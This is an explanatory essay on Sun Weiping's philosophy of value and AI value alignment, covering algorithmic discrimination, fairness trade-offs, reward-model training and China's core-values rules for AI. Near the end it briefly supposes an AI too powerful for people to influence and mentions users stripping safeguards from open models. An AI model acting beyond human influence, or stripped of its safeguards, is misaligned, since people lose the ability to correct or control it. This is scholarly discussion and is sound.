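# Sun Weiping on AI value alignment and putting human values into machines

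## Sun Weiping's work and the problem of value alignment

Sun Weiping (孙伟平) is a Chinese philosopher at Shanghai University. His older field is the philosophy of value (价值哲学), which studies what value is, how it relates to fact, and how people make and justify valuations. In recent years he has also written about artificial intelligence, specifically algorithms that discriminate, machines that take over human work, and the society that develops around such machines.

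Value alignment (价值对齐) means making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Sun has no known publication with that phrase in its title, so his position on it must be inferred from his other work. It is worth inferring because much writing on alignment takes "human values" as given and goes straight to the engineering, while Sun's training is in the study of values itself.

Chongqing University's *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024), a notice for a guest lecture, outlines Sun's career. He was deputy director of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the humanities and social sciences, and edited the journal *World Philosophy*. He is now a distinguished professor at Shanghai University, chair of the national committee on the philosophy of value, and a vice president of the Chinese Association for Dialectical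 Materialism. According to the notice, he has published 15 monographs and more than 300 papers and articles, some of them in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, and the *People's Daily*, its newspaper. Sun works well inside the official Marxist academy, and his vocabulary of labour, alienation and liberation comes from there.

Sun's turn to AI is hard to date exactly. The number of a major state grant behind one of his recent articles suggests 2019, and the first of the AI texts listed below came out in 2020. By April 2024, his hosts for a lecture in Chongqing were listing his research fields as axiology (the philosophy of value) and the "philosophy of intelligence". According to Chongqing University's summary of the lecture, *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024), Sun argued that automation will inevitably bring a surge in structural unemployment.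 He ended on the value and rights of labour, so he was still asking a value theorist's question about his new subject.

Four of his texts matter most here:

- 2020: an article in Chinese on AI and the "new alienation" of human beings (人工智能与人的"新异化"), in *Zhongguo shehui kexue* (Social Sciences in China). "New alienation" is Sun's term for AI, a human product, becoming an outside force that dominates people.
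- June 2022: *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022), in English, in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*. The title matches that of the 2020 article, and this is probably its English version.
- 2024: *On the Intelligent Society as a New Form of Technological Social Form* (2024), in Chinese, in the journal of Shanghai Normal University.
- 2024: *Algorithmic Discrimination and Social Justice from the Perspective of Value Philosophy* (2024), in English, again in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*.

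None of the four papers is openly available in full. Anyone can read the abstracts of the two English papers on the journal's site, but the full texts need a login. Only the abstract of the 2024 Chinese article is open, in Chinese and English, and the 2020 article is easiest to approach through the 2022 English paper. Abstracts give conclusions but very little of the reasoning behind them, so any account of Sun's theory of value has to be partly a reconstruction.

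### Two questions about one machine

Suppose the makers of a navigation app program it to find the quickest route. One morning the main road is blocked, and the app sends three hundred cars down a narrow street past a primary school just as the children arrive. The app has done what its makers specified, and each driver gets to work a few minutes sooner. Yet nearly everyone involved, including the drivers, would say that something has gone wrong, because they care about children's safety as well as speed, and the makers programmed the app to consider only speed.

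To put this right, the company's engineers would have to turn "safe for children" into something a program can use, perhaps a penalty on streets near schools at certain hours or a score computed from accident records. They would also have to check that the program applies the penalty properly in unusual cases, such as on a holiday or during a flood. All of this concerns how to make a machine follow a value.

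Suppose they succeed and can make the app follow any value they like. They still have to decide how many minutes of delay a driver should accept so that the people on the narrow street can have a quiet morning. Drivers, residents and a delivery firm will each give a different answer, and so will the company, which loses customers if a rival's app is faster. Better engineering won't settle this, because the disagreement is about which value the machine should follow, and how far.

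The standard definitions combine the two questions. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Peking University, defines the aim of alignment as making the behaviour of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values. These can conflict, as when the driver intends to take the quickest route but also values not endangering children. The survey then divides alignment into four aims: robustness (the system holds up in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (people can understand what it is doing), controllability (people can direct and stop it) and ethicality (it keeps to moral norms). Only ethicality requires a laboratory to take a position on drivers and residents, so it could make years of progress on the other three without doing so.

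Other Chinese writers on alignment do separate the questions. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models* starts from the large differences in value standards between human societies, and its abstract treats how to achieve alignment and what the standard should be as separate questions. It criticizes current practice for relying on a technocratic "cybernetics" (roughly, steering and correction), which may bring ethical risks of its own. Gan and Peng (2025), in *人工智能价值对齐的目标* (The Goal of AI Value Alignment), sort the candidate targets by scale, from the values of the user to those of a community to those on which all of humanity agrees. In the navigation case, these would be the driver's values, the town's values, and any values about traffic and schoolchildren that people everywhere share.

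Xu's attempt to narrow the second question would, if it worked, make a philosophy of value less necessary. In *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* (The Philosophical Challenge of the Human–Machine Alignment Problem to DeepSeek, a Chinese family of language models), Xu grants that alignment is more than engineering, because the human behaviour that a machine should match is itself full of disagreement between groups. He wants a machine to keep the harmless preconceptions that make cultures different and to screen out harmful prejudice. He distinguishes the two by how an agent processes information, rather than by what the belief is about. On his account, a prejudice is a preconception that the agent clings to despite striking counterexamples. This definition is appealing because engineers could in principle test for such stubbornness without judging anyone's culture.

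Xu's test works for factual generalisations like "people from that province are dishonest", which honest people from that province can refute. It does much less for "quiet matters more than speed", because it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. A resident who still holds that view after hearing all the traffic figures has not ignored any evidence, so the test does not resolve the dispute on the narrow street.

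### Value, need and the value subject

That difference between "people from that province are dishonest" and "quiet matters more than speed" is an example of the distinction between fact and value. *The Fact-Value Distinction* (2022), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, gives the version that David Hume and G. E. Moore share, in which people learn facts through the senses but cannot learn values that way. Hume thought values come from human passions, or desires, and not from the world, while Moore thought there are facts about value, but of a special, non-natural kind.

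Sun writes against the background of Chinese Marxist philosophers' own answer to Hume. Yang, Chen and Jiang (2009), in *"休谟问题"的价值困境及其当代解答* (The Value Dilemma of "Hume's Problem" and Its Contemporary Solution), call practice the bridge between fact and value. Yang Song (2018), in *马克思主义实践观的视角* (From the Perspective of the Marxist View of Practice), explains how. People produce things to meet their needs. When they consume what they have made, they learn from good or bad experience whether it meets the need, and they conclude that the product, and the way of producing it, does or does not have value. They also learn facts about the product. After enough repetitions, they know that things with certain factual features are valuable, and they start to speak as though the value followed directly from the features, as in "this bread is nourishing, so it's good bread".

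On this account, value lies in the fact that the bread meets a need the eater has. It is not a property of the bread alone or merely a feeling in the eater. (Marx also used "value" in a separate, economic sense, for the labour contained in a commodity.) The "subject" is the one who has the need and for whom the thing is good or bad.

The open abstracts don't show how much of this is Sun's own view, since none of them defines value or discusses Hume. If he has worked out a full theory, it is probably in the monographs. In the paper on algorithmic discrimination, Sun uses the term "value subject" twice. He lists the behaviour of "specific value subjects" who act on the basis of algorithms among the sources of discrimination, and among the remedies he calls for establishing "the status of all people as value subjects". He seems to share the general view that values belong to someone, since talk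 of value subjects would have little point otherwise. He may also tie value to needs, as Yang Song does, but this is a guess based on the people he associates with.

Specific subjects already act through algorithms, with their own interests and leanings, but all people ought to have the standing of a subject. This gap is, in effect, Sun's diagnosis. It fits the navigation app rather well, since the software treats the driver as a subject and finds good routes for them, but represents the resident, if at all, as a feature of the road.

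The same abstract also bears on the distinction between fact and value, though Sun does not present it that way. He argues that algorithms are not "value-neutral", and his reasons include the accuracy of the data, the standpoint of the designer and the "value selection" inside the algorithm. Accuracy is a matter of fact that can be checked and improved, but even an error-free map does not determine how much a quiet street is worth. Sun lists standpoint and value selection separately from accuracy, which suggests that perfectly accurate data would still leave them in place.

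### Why "whose values?" comes first

If value depends on a subject, then "this is a good route" is incomplete until someone says whom it is good for, just as "this house is nearer" is incomplete until someone says what it is nearer to. In logical notation, goodness becomes a relation between a thing *x* and a subject *s*, written good(*x*, *s*), rather than a property of the thing alone, written good(*x*). Anyone who gives a machine a goal chooses *s*, even without thinking about it. The makers of the navigation app chose the driver as the subject when they wrote "minimise travel time".

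Bringing in the residents does not remove the choice. Say the company now scores each route like this:

score = minutes saved for drivers − *w* × cars sent past houses

The minutes and the cars are facts the company can count, but counting cannot determine *w*, the rate at which it trades one group's good against another's. If *w* is zero, the residents are ignored, and if it is very high, the drivers' time hardly matters. Someone therefore has to decide whose values to follow before the engineers have a complete target to build towards. Sun does not set the argument out in this form, but it follows from taking his "value subjects" seriously and adding a machine that needs a goal.

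The Marxist argument from fact to value has the same difficulty. In Yang Song's account, people learn what is valuable by consuming things and seeing the results. This is convincing for bread, because the person who tries the loaf is the one who needs it. On the narrow street, the driver uses the route but the resident is harmed by it, and the experience of a thousand satisfied drivers would still strongly support the conclusion that the route is good. Practice reveals what is valuable to the people whose experience it includes. A company that tunes its software on users' ratings has this problem, since people who don't use the app don't rate it.

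Sun's account of the intelligent society makes this more pressing than it would be if only one app were at fault. He describes a whole form of society, comparable to agricultural or industrial society, that arises as information and intelligent technology spread through economic, political, cultural and social life. If he is right, very few people will be able to avoid it by declining to use a product, and most will be in the residents' position towards most of the systems that affect them.

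A follower of Moore would resist this whole line of thought. If there are facts about what is good, the question to ask about a machine is whether it does what is good, and "good for whom?" is at most a follow-up. Gan and Peng come close to this view. They want machines aligned with "natural justice", which they call the only moral law that really exists and define through game theory. A player who follows it treats every game of similar structure that involves any of the present players as one round of the same endlessly repeated game. The player cooperates in the first round, afterwards rewards or punishes the others according to what they did, and makes amends after defecting. This rule is not tied to any particular person or group, yet Gan and Peng reach it by first setting aside the user and the community in favour of all humanity, so they too begin by choosing a subject. This does not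 refute Moore, but it suggests that the question is hard to avoid in practice, even for people whose theory would let them.

Sun also wants designers to "embed" the values of justice in algorithms, and he writes as if justice were binding on everyone. But if every value is a value for some subject, for whom is justice a value? A clever discriminator may have no use for it. The most natural reply, again a reconstruction, is that justice is what one gets by taking *all* people as value subjects at once, so that everyone's needs count. Two of his three remedies, treating all people as value subjects and embedding justice, would then be a single idea. (The third is dynamic evaluation and supervision.) The reply still doesn't determine *w*, because equal standing rules out a weight of zero for the residents but allows a very large range of other weights.

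When Sun Weiping discusses who should have the status of a value subject, he names only people. Whether "all people" is too narrow depends on what one thinks of machines. He does accept that machines in some sense evaluate, since he lists the "independent evaluation and decision-making of intelligent systems" among the sources of discrimination. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue argue instead for a balanced structure with two subjects, humans and AI. They fear "reverse value alignment", in which values flow from machines to people, and think that a framework with humanity as the only subject helps to bring it on. (Sun Kaiqi, of Southeast University in Nanjing, does write about value alignment by name and is easy to confuse with Sun Weiping.)

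## How values enter algorithms and why they are hard to formalise

In his 2024 paper on algorithmic discrimination, Sun denies that algorithms are "value-neutral". He defines them as "strategy mechanisms" that run on data to solve problems and complete tasks. This definition weakens the obvious defence for the makers of the navigation app, which is that their software is unbiased because it only adds up minutes and picks the smallest total. A strategy always has a goal, and the app's goal of saving drivers' time did not come from arithmetic.

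### From data to discrimination

Sun's account runs from the collection and storage of data to its analysis by machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written out. An automated decision comes at the end, and Sun lists five things along the way that may make it discriminatory. His abstract gives no cases, so take a firm that trains a program on its old personnel files to choose new recruits. (The example is an illustration, not Sun's.)

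The designer's standpoint enters when someone decides what makes a good recruit. If the designer defines one as someone who stays for five years, the program will mark down groups whose members more often leave to look after children. The source and accuracy of the data matter because the files describe only people the firm hired. If it hired few people from one district, the program has little information for judging applicants from there. Storage matters too, because a database holds only the fields someone created. If there is a field for years of service but none for helping colleagues, the program cannot learn that helping colleagues matters. Sun's next item, the "value load and value selection" inside the algorithm, would cover choices such as how many good applicants the firm will turn away to avoid one bad one.

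Values also enter through the people who act on the output. A manager may accept low scores for one group without question but double-check low scores for another. The last source Sun lists is the system's own "independent evaluation and decision-making". A hiring program might find that postcodes predict which employees stay, and start using them although nobody programmed it to.

These causes can reinforce one another. Gu and Guo (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* (The Public Governance of Algorithmic Bias), list user feedback loops among the causes of distorted algorithmic decisions. In the hiring case, applicants the program rejects never appear in the records as successful hires, so the next version is even less likely to select people like them. A small bias can grow this way without any further human prejudice. This makes "dynamic evaluation and supervision" the most practical of Sun's three remedies,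 because a single check before launch would miss a bias that develops afterwards.

Some Chinese philosophers think this kind of criticism brings in ethics too early. In *在伦理之前* (Before Ethical Thoughts), Xu Meng calls data dependence, bias and opacity "innate technical defects" of machine learning and argues that people should discuss them first as technical problems rather than as moral failings. Xu Meng is right that good intentions don't help a program trained on too few examples. But engineers still have to decide what counts as a defect. If the program's error rate is 2% for one group and 5% for another, someone has to decide whether that gap is tolerable and how much the firm should spend on closing it.

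Mao and Guo (2026), in *迈向算法正义* (Towards Algorithmic Justice), argue that society constructs algorithmic discrimination, which reflects past and present injustices rather than being a new form of inequality caused by technical faults. Sun emphasises what is new. He calls algorithmic discrimination more extensive, accurate, targeted and concealed than the familiar social kind, and even "cunning". The two views are compatible if algorithms extend the reach of existing injustices. A prejudiced manager turns people away from one firm, and colleagues may notice. If two hundred firms buy the same hiring program, it can reject the same person at every one, and no single firm will see the pattern.

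Sun's argument has a bigger gap. If no algorithm is value-neutral, then an algorithm with justice embedded in it isn't neutral either, so the lack of neutrality can't be what is wrong with the unjust ones. Calling an algorithm discriminatory requires a standard. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* makes a related point about policy and activism, where calling an algorithm biased imposes a value-laden idea of bias on other people, along with demands that they fix the algorithm or compensate its victims. The paper argues that such demands need a public justification. Sun's abstract names justice as the standard but doesn't define it, and a programmer who wanted to follow his advice would need a definition or some substitute.

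### Obstacles to writing a value down

Formalisation means turning a value into something a machine can use, such as a rule, a score or a set of labelled examples. In his call to "embed" justice, Sun assumes that people can do this. He doesn't discuss the difficulty in general terms, and he comes close to raising only two of the four obstacles below.

Sun does not mention two problems that make values hard to formalise. The first is that most value words are vague. Everyone understands "near a school", but a program that penalises traffic within 200 metres of one will ignore traffic at 201 metres. The second is that the right rule depends on context. An employer shouldn't ask an accountant's age, but a film director casting a ten-year-old has to. A programmer can add exceptions, and exceptions to those, but can never be sure the list is complete.

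Sun comes closer to addressing the gap between what people have done and what they ought to do, because he includes the source of data among the causes of discrimination. The firm's files record whom it hired, which may differ from whom it should have hired. Collecting more files of the same sort would only help a program imitate the old managers' decisions more closely, and a program that predicted those decisions perfectly would also reproduce the managers' prejudices.

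The remaining obstacle is that values conflict. Sun's phrase "value selection" implies this, since there would be no need to select among values that never conflicted. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts and parole officials use to predict who will commit another crime. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that the program wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Yet black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both sides were right about the numbers, but one measured fairness by the errors that people suffered and the other by what the score meant.

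Computer scientists then proved that a program can almost never satisfy both measures when the groups differ in how often the predicted thing occurs. In another example that is not Sun's, two groups of 100 people apply for a training course. In group A 50 are qualified, and in group B 20 are. A test accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of those it accepts in each group are qualified, so an acceptance is equally reliable in both. It accepts 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people in group A, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people in group B. That means it wrongly accepts 20% of the 50 unqualified people in group A but only 5% of the 80 in group B. This difference arises entirely because the groups had different numbers of qualified people to begin with.

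### The same applicants with a perfect test

Perfect prediction removes that conflict, because a test that makes no errors makes none in either group. An engineer might therefore hope that fairness will take care of itself as the technology improves. It won't, because there is at least one more measure of fairness in use, which asks whether a program accepts the same share of each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to the American legal idea of disparate impact. With a perfect test and 70 places, the two rules come out like this:

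| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification only | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 35 | 35 | 15, all from A | 15, all from B |

People can call either rule fair. The first treats equally qualified applicants alike. The second makes sense to someone who thinks that group B has fewer qualified people only because it had worse schools, and that the course should not pass that disadvantage on. The course could also compromise by taking 50 − *k* people from group A and 20 + *k* from group B, with *k* anywhere from 0 to 15. Raising *k* by 1 means rejecting one more qualified person and accepting one more unqualified person. The code has to contain some value of *k*. A programmer who simply ranks people by qualification sets it to 0, even if they have never heard of the problem.

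Everyone's qualifications are known in this example, so better data would not help. Critics of the statistical approach can fairly reply that fairness is more than a ratio. Green and Hu, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, say that treating such conflicts as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The college could add places, or teach group B's applicants for a year before testing them. Either may well be better than any value of *k*, but a program that fills 70 places this autumn still has to use one.

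### Could a moral theory supply the number?

Xu Yingjin, whose test for prejudice came up earlier, has argued that moral philosophy can't help much with *k*. In *边沁、罗尔斯与分配正义的算法化研究* (A Study of Bentham, Rawls and the Algorithmisation of Distributive Justice), Xu Yingjin (2022) tries to program three moral theories into a driverless tram that can't stop in time and must run over either one person or five.

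Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism aims at the greatest total happiness. Xu's first program saves the larger group, but this counts lives instead of happiness, and the one person it sacrifices might be a scientific genius. His second program adds up the happiness each life will bring to the world. He asks what would have happened if Einstein had died as a child. Humanity might have missed out on nuclear energy but been spared nuclear weapons, and nobody can calculate the net effect on happiness. The third program measures how much pleasure the public feels at each outcome, which is easier. Xu then imagines a country of extreme nationalists at war, with one of their own on one track and five of the enemy on the other. The program kills the five because the public enjoys it. John Stuart Mill's later utilitarianism avoids this result by considering consequences over a much longer time, but those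 are as hard to calculate as the effects of Einstein's life.

John Rawls held that fair rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. When not everyone can be safe, Xu says, a follower of Rawls equalises the chances, as a platoon commander might by drawing lots for a dangerous job, excusing the wounded and including himself. But the people on the tracks can't take part in such a procedure, and the driver isn't at risk. Xu's deeper objection is that Rawls assumes information is freely available. If information is scarce, people need a fair rule for sharing it, but they need information to agree on that rule, which creates an infinite regress. Rawls also allows inequalities that benefit the worst off, but to apply this a program would have to know how much reward each talented person needs in order to work harder, which is information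 the veil is meant to hide.

Virtue ethics, which judges people by their character, looks the easiest to compute, since a state could score everyone's past conduct and the tram could be programmed to spare the side with the higher total. Xu's best objection is a paradox about Zhou Chu, a legendary ruffian who reformed. Suppose Zhou decides to jump in front of the tram to save five respected officials. If his courage earns him enough points to outscore all five, the system should not let him die for them. But if he stays where he is, his score is low and he should jump. Xu notes that such a paradox would crash the system.

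He therefore concludes that almost no mainstream moral theory can be turned completely into an algorithm. He still allows algorithms an auxiliary role, and he thinks a future general AI might learn to judge situations as people do, by perceiving them. His argument is weak in places. A human utilitarian couldn't do the sum about Einstein either, so it is an objection to the theory more than to programming it. And Rawls meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, so it matters little if they can't settle which way a tram should go. But a more modest conclusion holds, which is that the theories need inputs they don't contain, and people who accept the same theory can disagree about those inputs. To get *k* from utilitarianism, the college must first say how much an unqualified student gains from a place, and to get it from Rawls, it must say who is worst off.

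### Learning instead of defining

Engineers have a strong reply to this, which is that nobody has to write the theory down. Children learn what "rude" means from examples and corrections, and can then recognise rudeness in situations their parents never mentioned. Modern language models learn in a similar way. *The Alignment of Values* (2025) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people sort answers by quality, and developers use the sorted answers to train a second program, the reward model, to infer what people prefer. They then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Some developers, including Anthropic, also write down principles in ordinary language and have a model judge answers against them.

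This reply resolves much of the problem of vagueness and context. A current model can follow an instruction such as "be considerate to people who live along the route" without a figure in metres, and it can adjust sensibly for a flood. Xu's tram programs, which use fixed sums, are a poor guide to what such systems can do. For many everyday values, on which nearly all raters agree, learning from examples works better than any definition a philosopher could offer.

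It does less well where the raters disagree, and the mathematics of the reward model makes this easy to see. In the usual version, the model gives each answer a score *r* and fits the scores to the raters' choices with this formula:

P(raters prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))

Suppose the company behind the navigation app asks raters to choose between a quiet route and a fast one, and 30% of drivers prefer the quiet route, compared with 80% of residents. With 80 drivers and 20 residents on the panel, 40% of the choices favour the quiet route, and it scores about 0.41 lower than the fast one. With 50 of each, 55% favour the quiet route, and it scores about 0.20 higher. The routes, the software and everyone's opinions are the same in both cases. The company's choice of raters now sets the weight *w* that it once had to write into its formula.

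Learning from feedback also resembles Xu's third program, since both measure how people react to outcomes and treat that reaction as the standard. If the raters were Xu's nationalists, the machine would learn nationalist values. Raters' preferences are still a record of behaviour, with the same gap between "is" and "ought" as the firm's old personnel files.

Written principles can correct for this, for instance by telling the model to give no weight to pleasure in other people's deaths. But someone has to write the principle, and one vague enough for everyone to accept may settle very little. "Treat applicants fairly" is compatible with every value of *k* from 0 to 15. If the model picks the value itself, that is Sun's "independent evaluation" by a machine. Someone who writes the principle "select by qualification alone" has chosen a *k* of 0.

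Researchers have proposed richer ways of learning, but the same choice arises in each. *The Alignment of Values* would let a model learn by interacting freely in a simulated society and adjusting to feedback there, so whoever builds the society decides what its inhabitants reward. Jin and Liu (2025), in *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence*, want to build psychological mechanisms into the design of AI, drawing on theories of how people form values and make moral decisions. Those theories could make a machine reason more like a person, but people themselves disagree about *k*. Microsoft's *Value Compass* project instead evaluates which values a model already has and how they influence its behaviour. Such an evaluation might show that a college's selection program behaves as though *k* were 3, which would be useful to know, but the college would still have to decide whether 3 is too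 low.

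## Whose values a machine should follow

If value pluralism is true, several reasonable values or value systems conflict and no single scale ranks them all, so the college can't hand the choice of *k* to an impartial expert. One of Sun's open abstracts puts forward a shared standard, though none of them discusses pluralism. Sun and He Min (2024), in *社会主义核心价值观* (Socialist Core Values), describe the Chinese state's official list of values as the "greatest common denominator" of what the people widely accept. They say the list took shape as the Communist Party led the country's modernisation, and that it now gives that modernisation its goals, principles, methods and standards.

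Sun is not known to have written about applying the core values to AI. One could infer that the core values, as a standard for modernisation as a whole, also cover the machines it produces. But in his paper on algorithmic discrimination, Sun wants "all people" to have the status of value subjects, whereas the people who share the core values are the people of China. A machine built to satisfy both papers would sometimes have conflicting requirements.

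### Two official lists

A study guide from Beijing Forestry University arranges the twelve core values on three levels:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Nation | prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony |
| Society | freedom, equality, justice, rule of law |
| Individual | patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness |

Scholars had proposed more than 80 versions of the socialist core values, according to Jiang Yingchun (2014) in *社会主义核心价值观凝练的多维视角、分歧原因与争论焦点* (Perspectives, Disagreements and Disputes in Condensing the Socialist Core Values). Some wanted the list to express the essence of socialism, and others wanted it to reflect values found worldwide. The Party settled on the present wording at its 2012 congress. The constitution now says that the state advocates these values, as Dai Mucai notes in *论坚定社会主义核心价值观自信* (On Firm Confidence in the Socialist Core Values).

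Developers also have a legal duty to follow the list. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold the socialist core values. It also forbids certain output, including content that incites subversion of state power or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. A separate clause, closer to Sun's concerns, requires providers to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data, on grounds including ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation and health.

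A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, turns this into a test. It lists 31 risks and classes the first eight as violations of the core values. Nearly all eight are kinds of forbidden content, much like those in Article 4. Testers sample a model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. Because the standard tests for these eight risks and not for the twelve values themselves, a model can pass without being especially friendly or doing anything for prosperity. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, added new duties but left Article 4 unchanged. China still had no full AI law in June 2026, when *中國人工智能立法* (China's AI Legislation, 2026) described the country as stepping up its research on legislation and preparing to draft one.

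At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shaping AI's values by a different list, the common values of humanity: peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. He first named these six at the United Nations in September 2015.

*用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观* (Shaping AI's Values with the Common Values of Humanity), a *People's Daily* commentary of 26 November 2026, sets out what each value might require. For peace, developers should put humanity's common security above technical efficiency. Fairness means that all countries take part equally in research and rule-making, and justice must be built into the design, training, deployment and evaluation of algorithms. (The commentator and Sun both use the word "embed", but it is too common in this literature to show any influence.) Democracy mainly means giving the Global South a stronger voice, though the commentator also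 wants the public to take part in algorithmic decisions that affect their rights. Freedom means protecting people's standing as subjects.

Regulation requires developers to follow the core values, while the July call is so far a political statement. Only the core values include patriotism, although in theory the two lists can't clash. Zhang Sanyuan (2022) describes a "dialectical unity" in which Chinese values contain the basic spirit of the common values and also take direction from them.

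### One river and three answers

An invented case shows how aligning an AI system with its user, the nation or humanity can lead to different choices. A power company runs a dam on a river that flows into a neighbouring country. In a dry summer, the manager asks an AI system what to do with the water behind the dam. The company would earn most by holding it until winter, when electricity prices are high. The country's own farmers could use all of it now. Farmers across the border need it just as badly, and they get only the water the dam releases.

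The best argument for following the user is that people usually know their own needs better than a distant developer does, and a tool that overrides its owner's values imposes somebody else's. In earlier writing on AI and ethics, Sun imagined an assistant of this kind. Its owner believes in not doing to others what they would not want done to themselves, and hates it when their child is rude to them. When the owner is impatient with their own elderly parents, the assistant points out that they are breaking their own principle. The assistant improves its owner without bringing in outside values, but this works only because the owner's principle already covers other people. If the dam manager cares only about profit, the assistant will advise holding the water, and farmers in both countries will lose their crops.

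A national community can make one rule for people who disagree and enforce it on all of them, including the power company. Pei Xuejin's *习近平"确立价值观最大公约数"论断的深刻蕴涵与重要创新* (The Meaning and Innovation of Xi Jinping's Thesis on a Common Denominator of Values) quotes Xi's argument that a country of 1.3 billion people and 56 ethnic groups needs a common denominator of values for its people to work together. Sun has also used this target. In the same earlier writing, he welcomed monitoring systems that help the public and the authorities expose and punish people who fall below society's moral minimum. In the river case, a machine that follows the nation's values will probably send the water to the home country's fields, since the foreign farmers are outside the community and nobody asked them.

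Only the third target, the shared values of humanity, includes everyone. The philosopher Sun Chunchen (2022), in *Shared Values of Humanity Are the Ethical Foundation*, presents these values as the "largest common ground" of peoples whose values differ. This target also fits best with Sun Weiping's "all people", and it is practical because AI systems, like rivers, cross borders. A machine that follows it will let some of the water through. It is hard to say how much, because "fairness" does not specify an amount and there is no world parliament to set one.

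### Natural justice and the missing number

Gan and Peng try to supply the number. Under their natural justice, each player should cooperate first and then reward or punish. They define cooperation as playing one's part in an arrangement that is stable, efficient and fair. Stable means that nobody gains by departing from it alone, efficient means that nobody can gain more without someone else losing, and fair means that the weighted gains of all the players are equal.

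Suppose the two countries have 12 units of water to divide, and both gain nothing if they fail to agree. The fair division then satisfies

*w*₁ × (units kept at home) = *w*₂ × (units sent across the border)

where the weights express how much a unit counts for each side. With equal weights, each side gets 6. If a unit counts for twice as much abroad, the foreign farmers get only 4, because 4 units there balance 8 at home. If it counts for half as much, they get 8. Every one of these divisions is fair by the definition, so everything depends on the weights.

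Gan and Peng answer that in human societies culture determines the weights. That may work for a dispute between two villages with the same customs, but the river runs through two cultures, which may value a unit differently. Gan and Peng chose their target because it rises above every community, yet the weights it depends on have to come from one of them. They list the weights as an open problem, but only for a future society of people and machines.

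They also offer three reasons to expect that people would agree on natural justice. They find it in moral traditions everywhere, they think people would choose it behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, and they predict that it would win a vote by a wide margin. The prediction is a conjecture based on the first reason, so it adds little. Their evidence from moral traditions comes mostly from Chinese classics, such as Confucius on repaying kindness with kindness and Mozi on mutual love. Most traditions do praise cooperation, but they agree much less on punishment. Christianity, for example, teaches people to turn the other cheek.

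Gan and Peng themselves ask whether an AI would still follow natural justice if it became so strong that people could no longer affect the outcome. The same doubt applies to the river, because farmers downstream can't hold back water from a country upstream. Gan and Peng can reply that their rule treats all games of similar structure as one, so third parties can punish too. A country that cheats on this river may suffer for it on another where it lies downstream. This is a good reply for countries, which have many neighbours and many rivers, but it wouldn't help against an AI stronger than everyone combined.

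### What an official list leaves out

Sun calls the core values 最大公约数, the arithmetic term for "greatest common divisor". The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, but adding 35 to the group lowers it to 1, and adding a number can never raise it. Similarly, a list containing only the values everybody accepts would get shorter with every group that joined. A list that stays at twelve must either describe a very like-minded people or use words that different groups understand differently.

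A Mongolian-speaking family might ask a tutoring program whether their daughter should do her homework in Mongolian or Mandarin. The family and the local school may both believe in equality, but the school may think it means the same language for every child, and the family equal support for every language. If the program follows the official reading, its answer will leave out the family's view, even though they accept every word on the list. Pei defends the list by arguing that the method behind it is to seek common ground while differences remain, with the people themselves as the subject of the core values. This is a reasonable aim, but someone would have to ask minorities whether they recognise the result. Sun and He say that the people widely accept the values, but their abstract mentions no survey.

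The values on the list can also conflict with each other. Wang Jiangwei and Hu Zhuo (2020), in *社会主义核心价值观表述次序中的价值秩序* (The Order of Values in the Wording of the Socialist Core Values), argue that the order in which the values are listed partly shows how to resolve these conflicts. The national values run from the material to the spiritual, the social values from ends to means, and the individual values from the particular to the general. Freedom, the first social value, is therefore an end, and the rule of law, the last, is a means to it. This could help a judge decide what a law is for, but it helps less when values from different groups conflict, such as freedom and harmony. The order is also ambiguous, since prosperity might come first because it is the most important national value or just because a poor country needs it soonest. Wang and Hu claim to offer only a preliminary and partial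 solution.

He Lai (2020), in *关系性价值观* (Relational Values), instead proposes higher-level values to regulate how value systems treat one another: respect for each other's freedom, mutual recognition and social justice. These suit the Mongolian-speaking family fairly well, because they require the school to listen. But people who think children should obey their elders will see respect for freedom as one more contestable value. *人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* (An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in AI Value Alignment, 2026) proposes the more modest rule that every concrete value target is incomplete and open to revision, provided that whoever revises it gives the fullest reasons they can. Under this rule, an official list would need a public procedure for challenging how a machine applies it.

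### Whose data?

Even a list with the right words on it may end up reflecting the values of those who control the data. Xu describes two ways of distributing that control, named after Chinese dynasties. In the "Zhou" way, named for a dynasty whose kings left much of the government to local lords, a company releases a model such as DeepSeek that users can download and retrain to suit themselves. In the "Qin" way, named for the first centralised empire, a company such as OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT and sets the rules for everyone. Local control protects cultural differences but lets a malicious user remove the safeguards. Central control keeps the safeguards in place at the expense of those differences.

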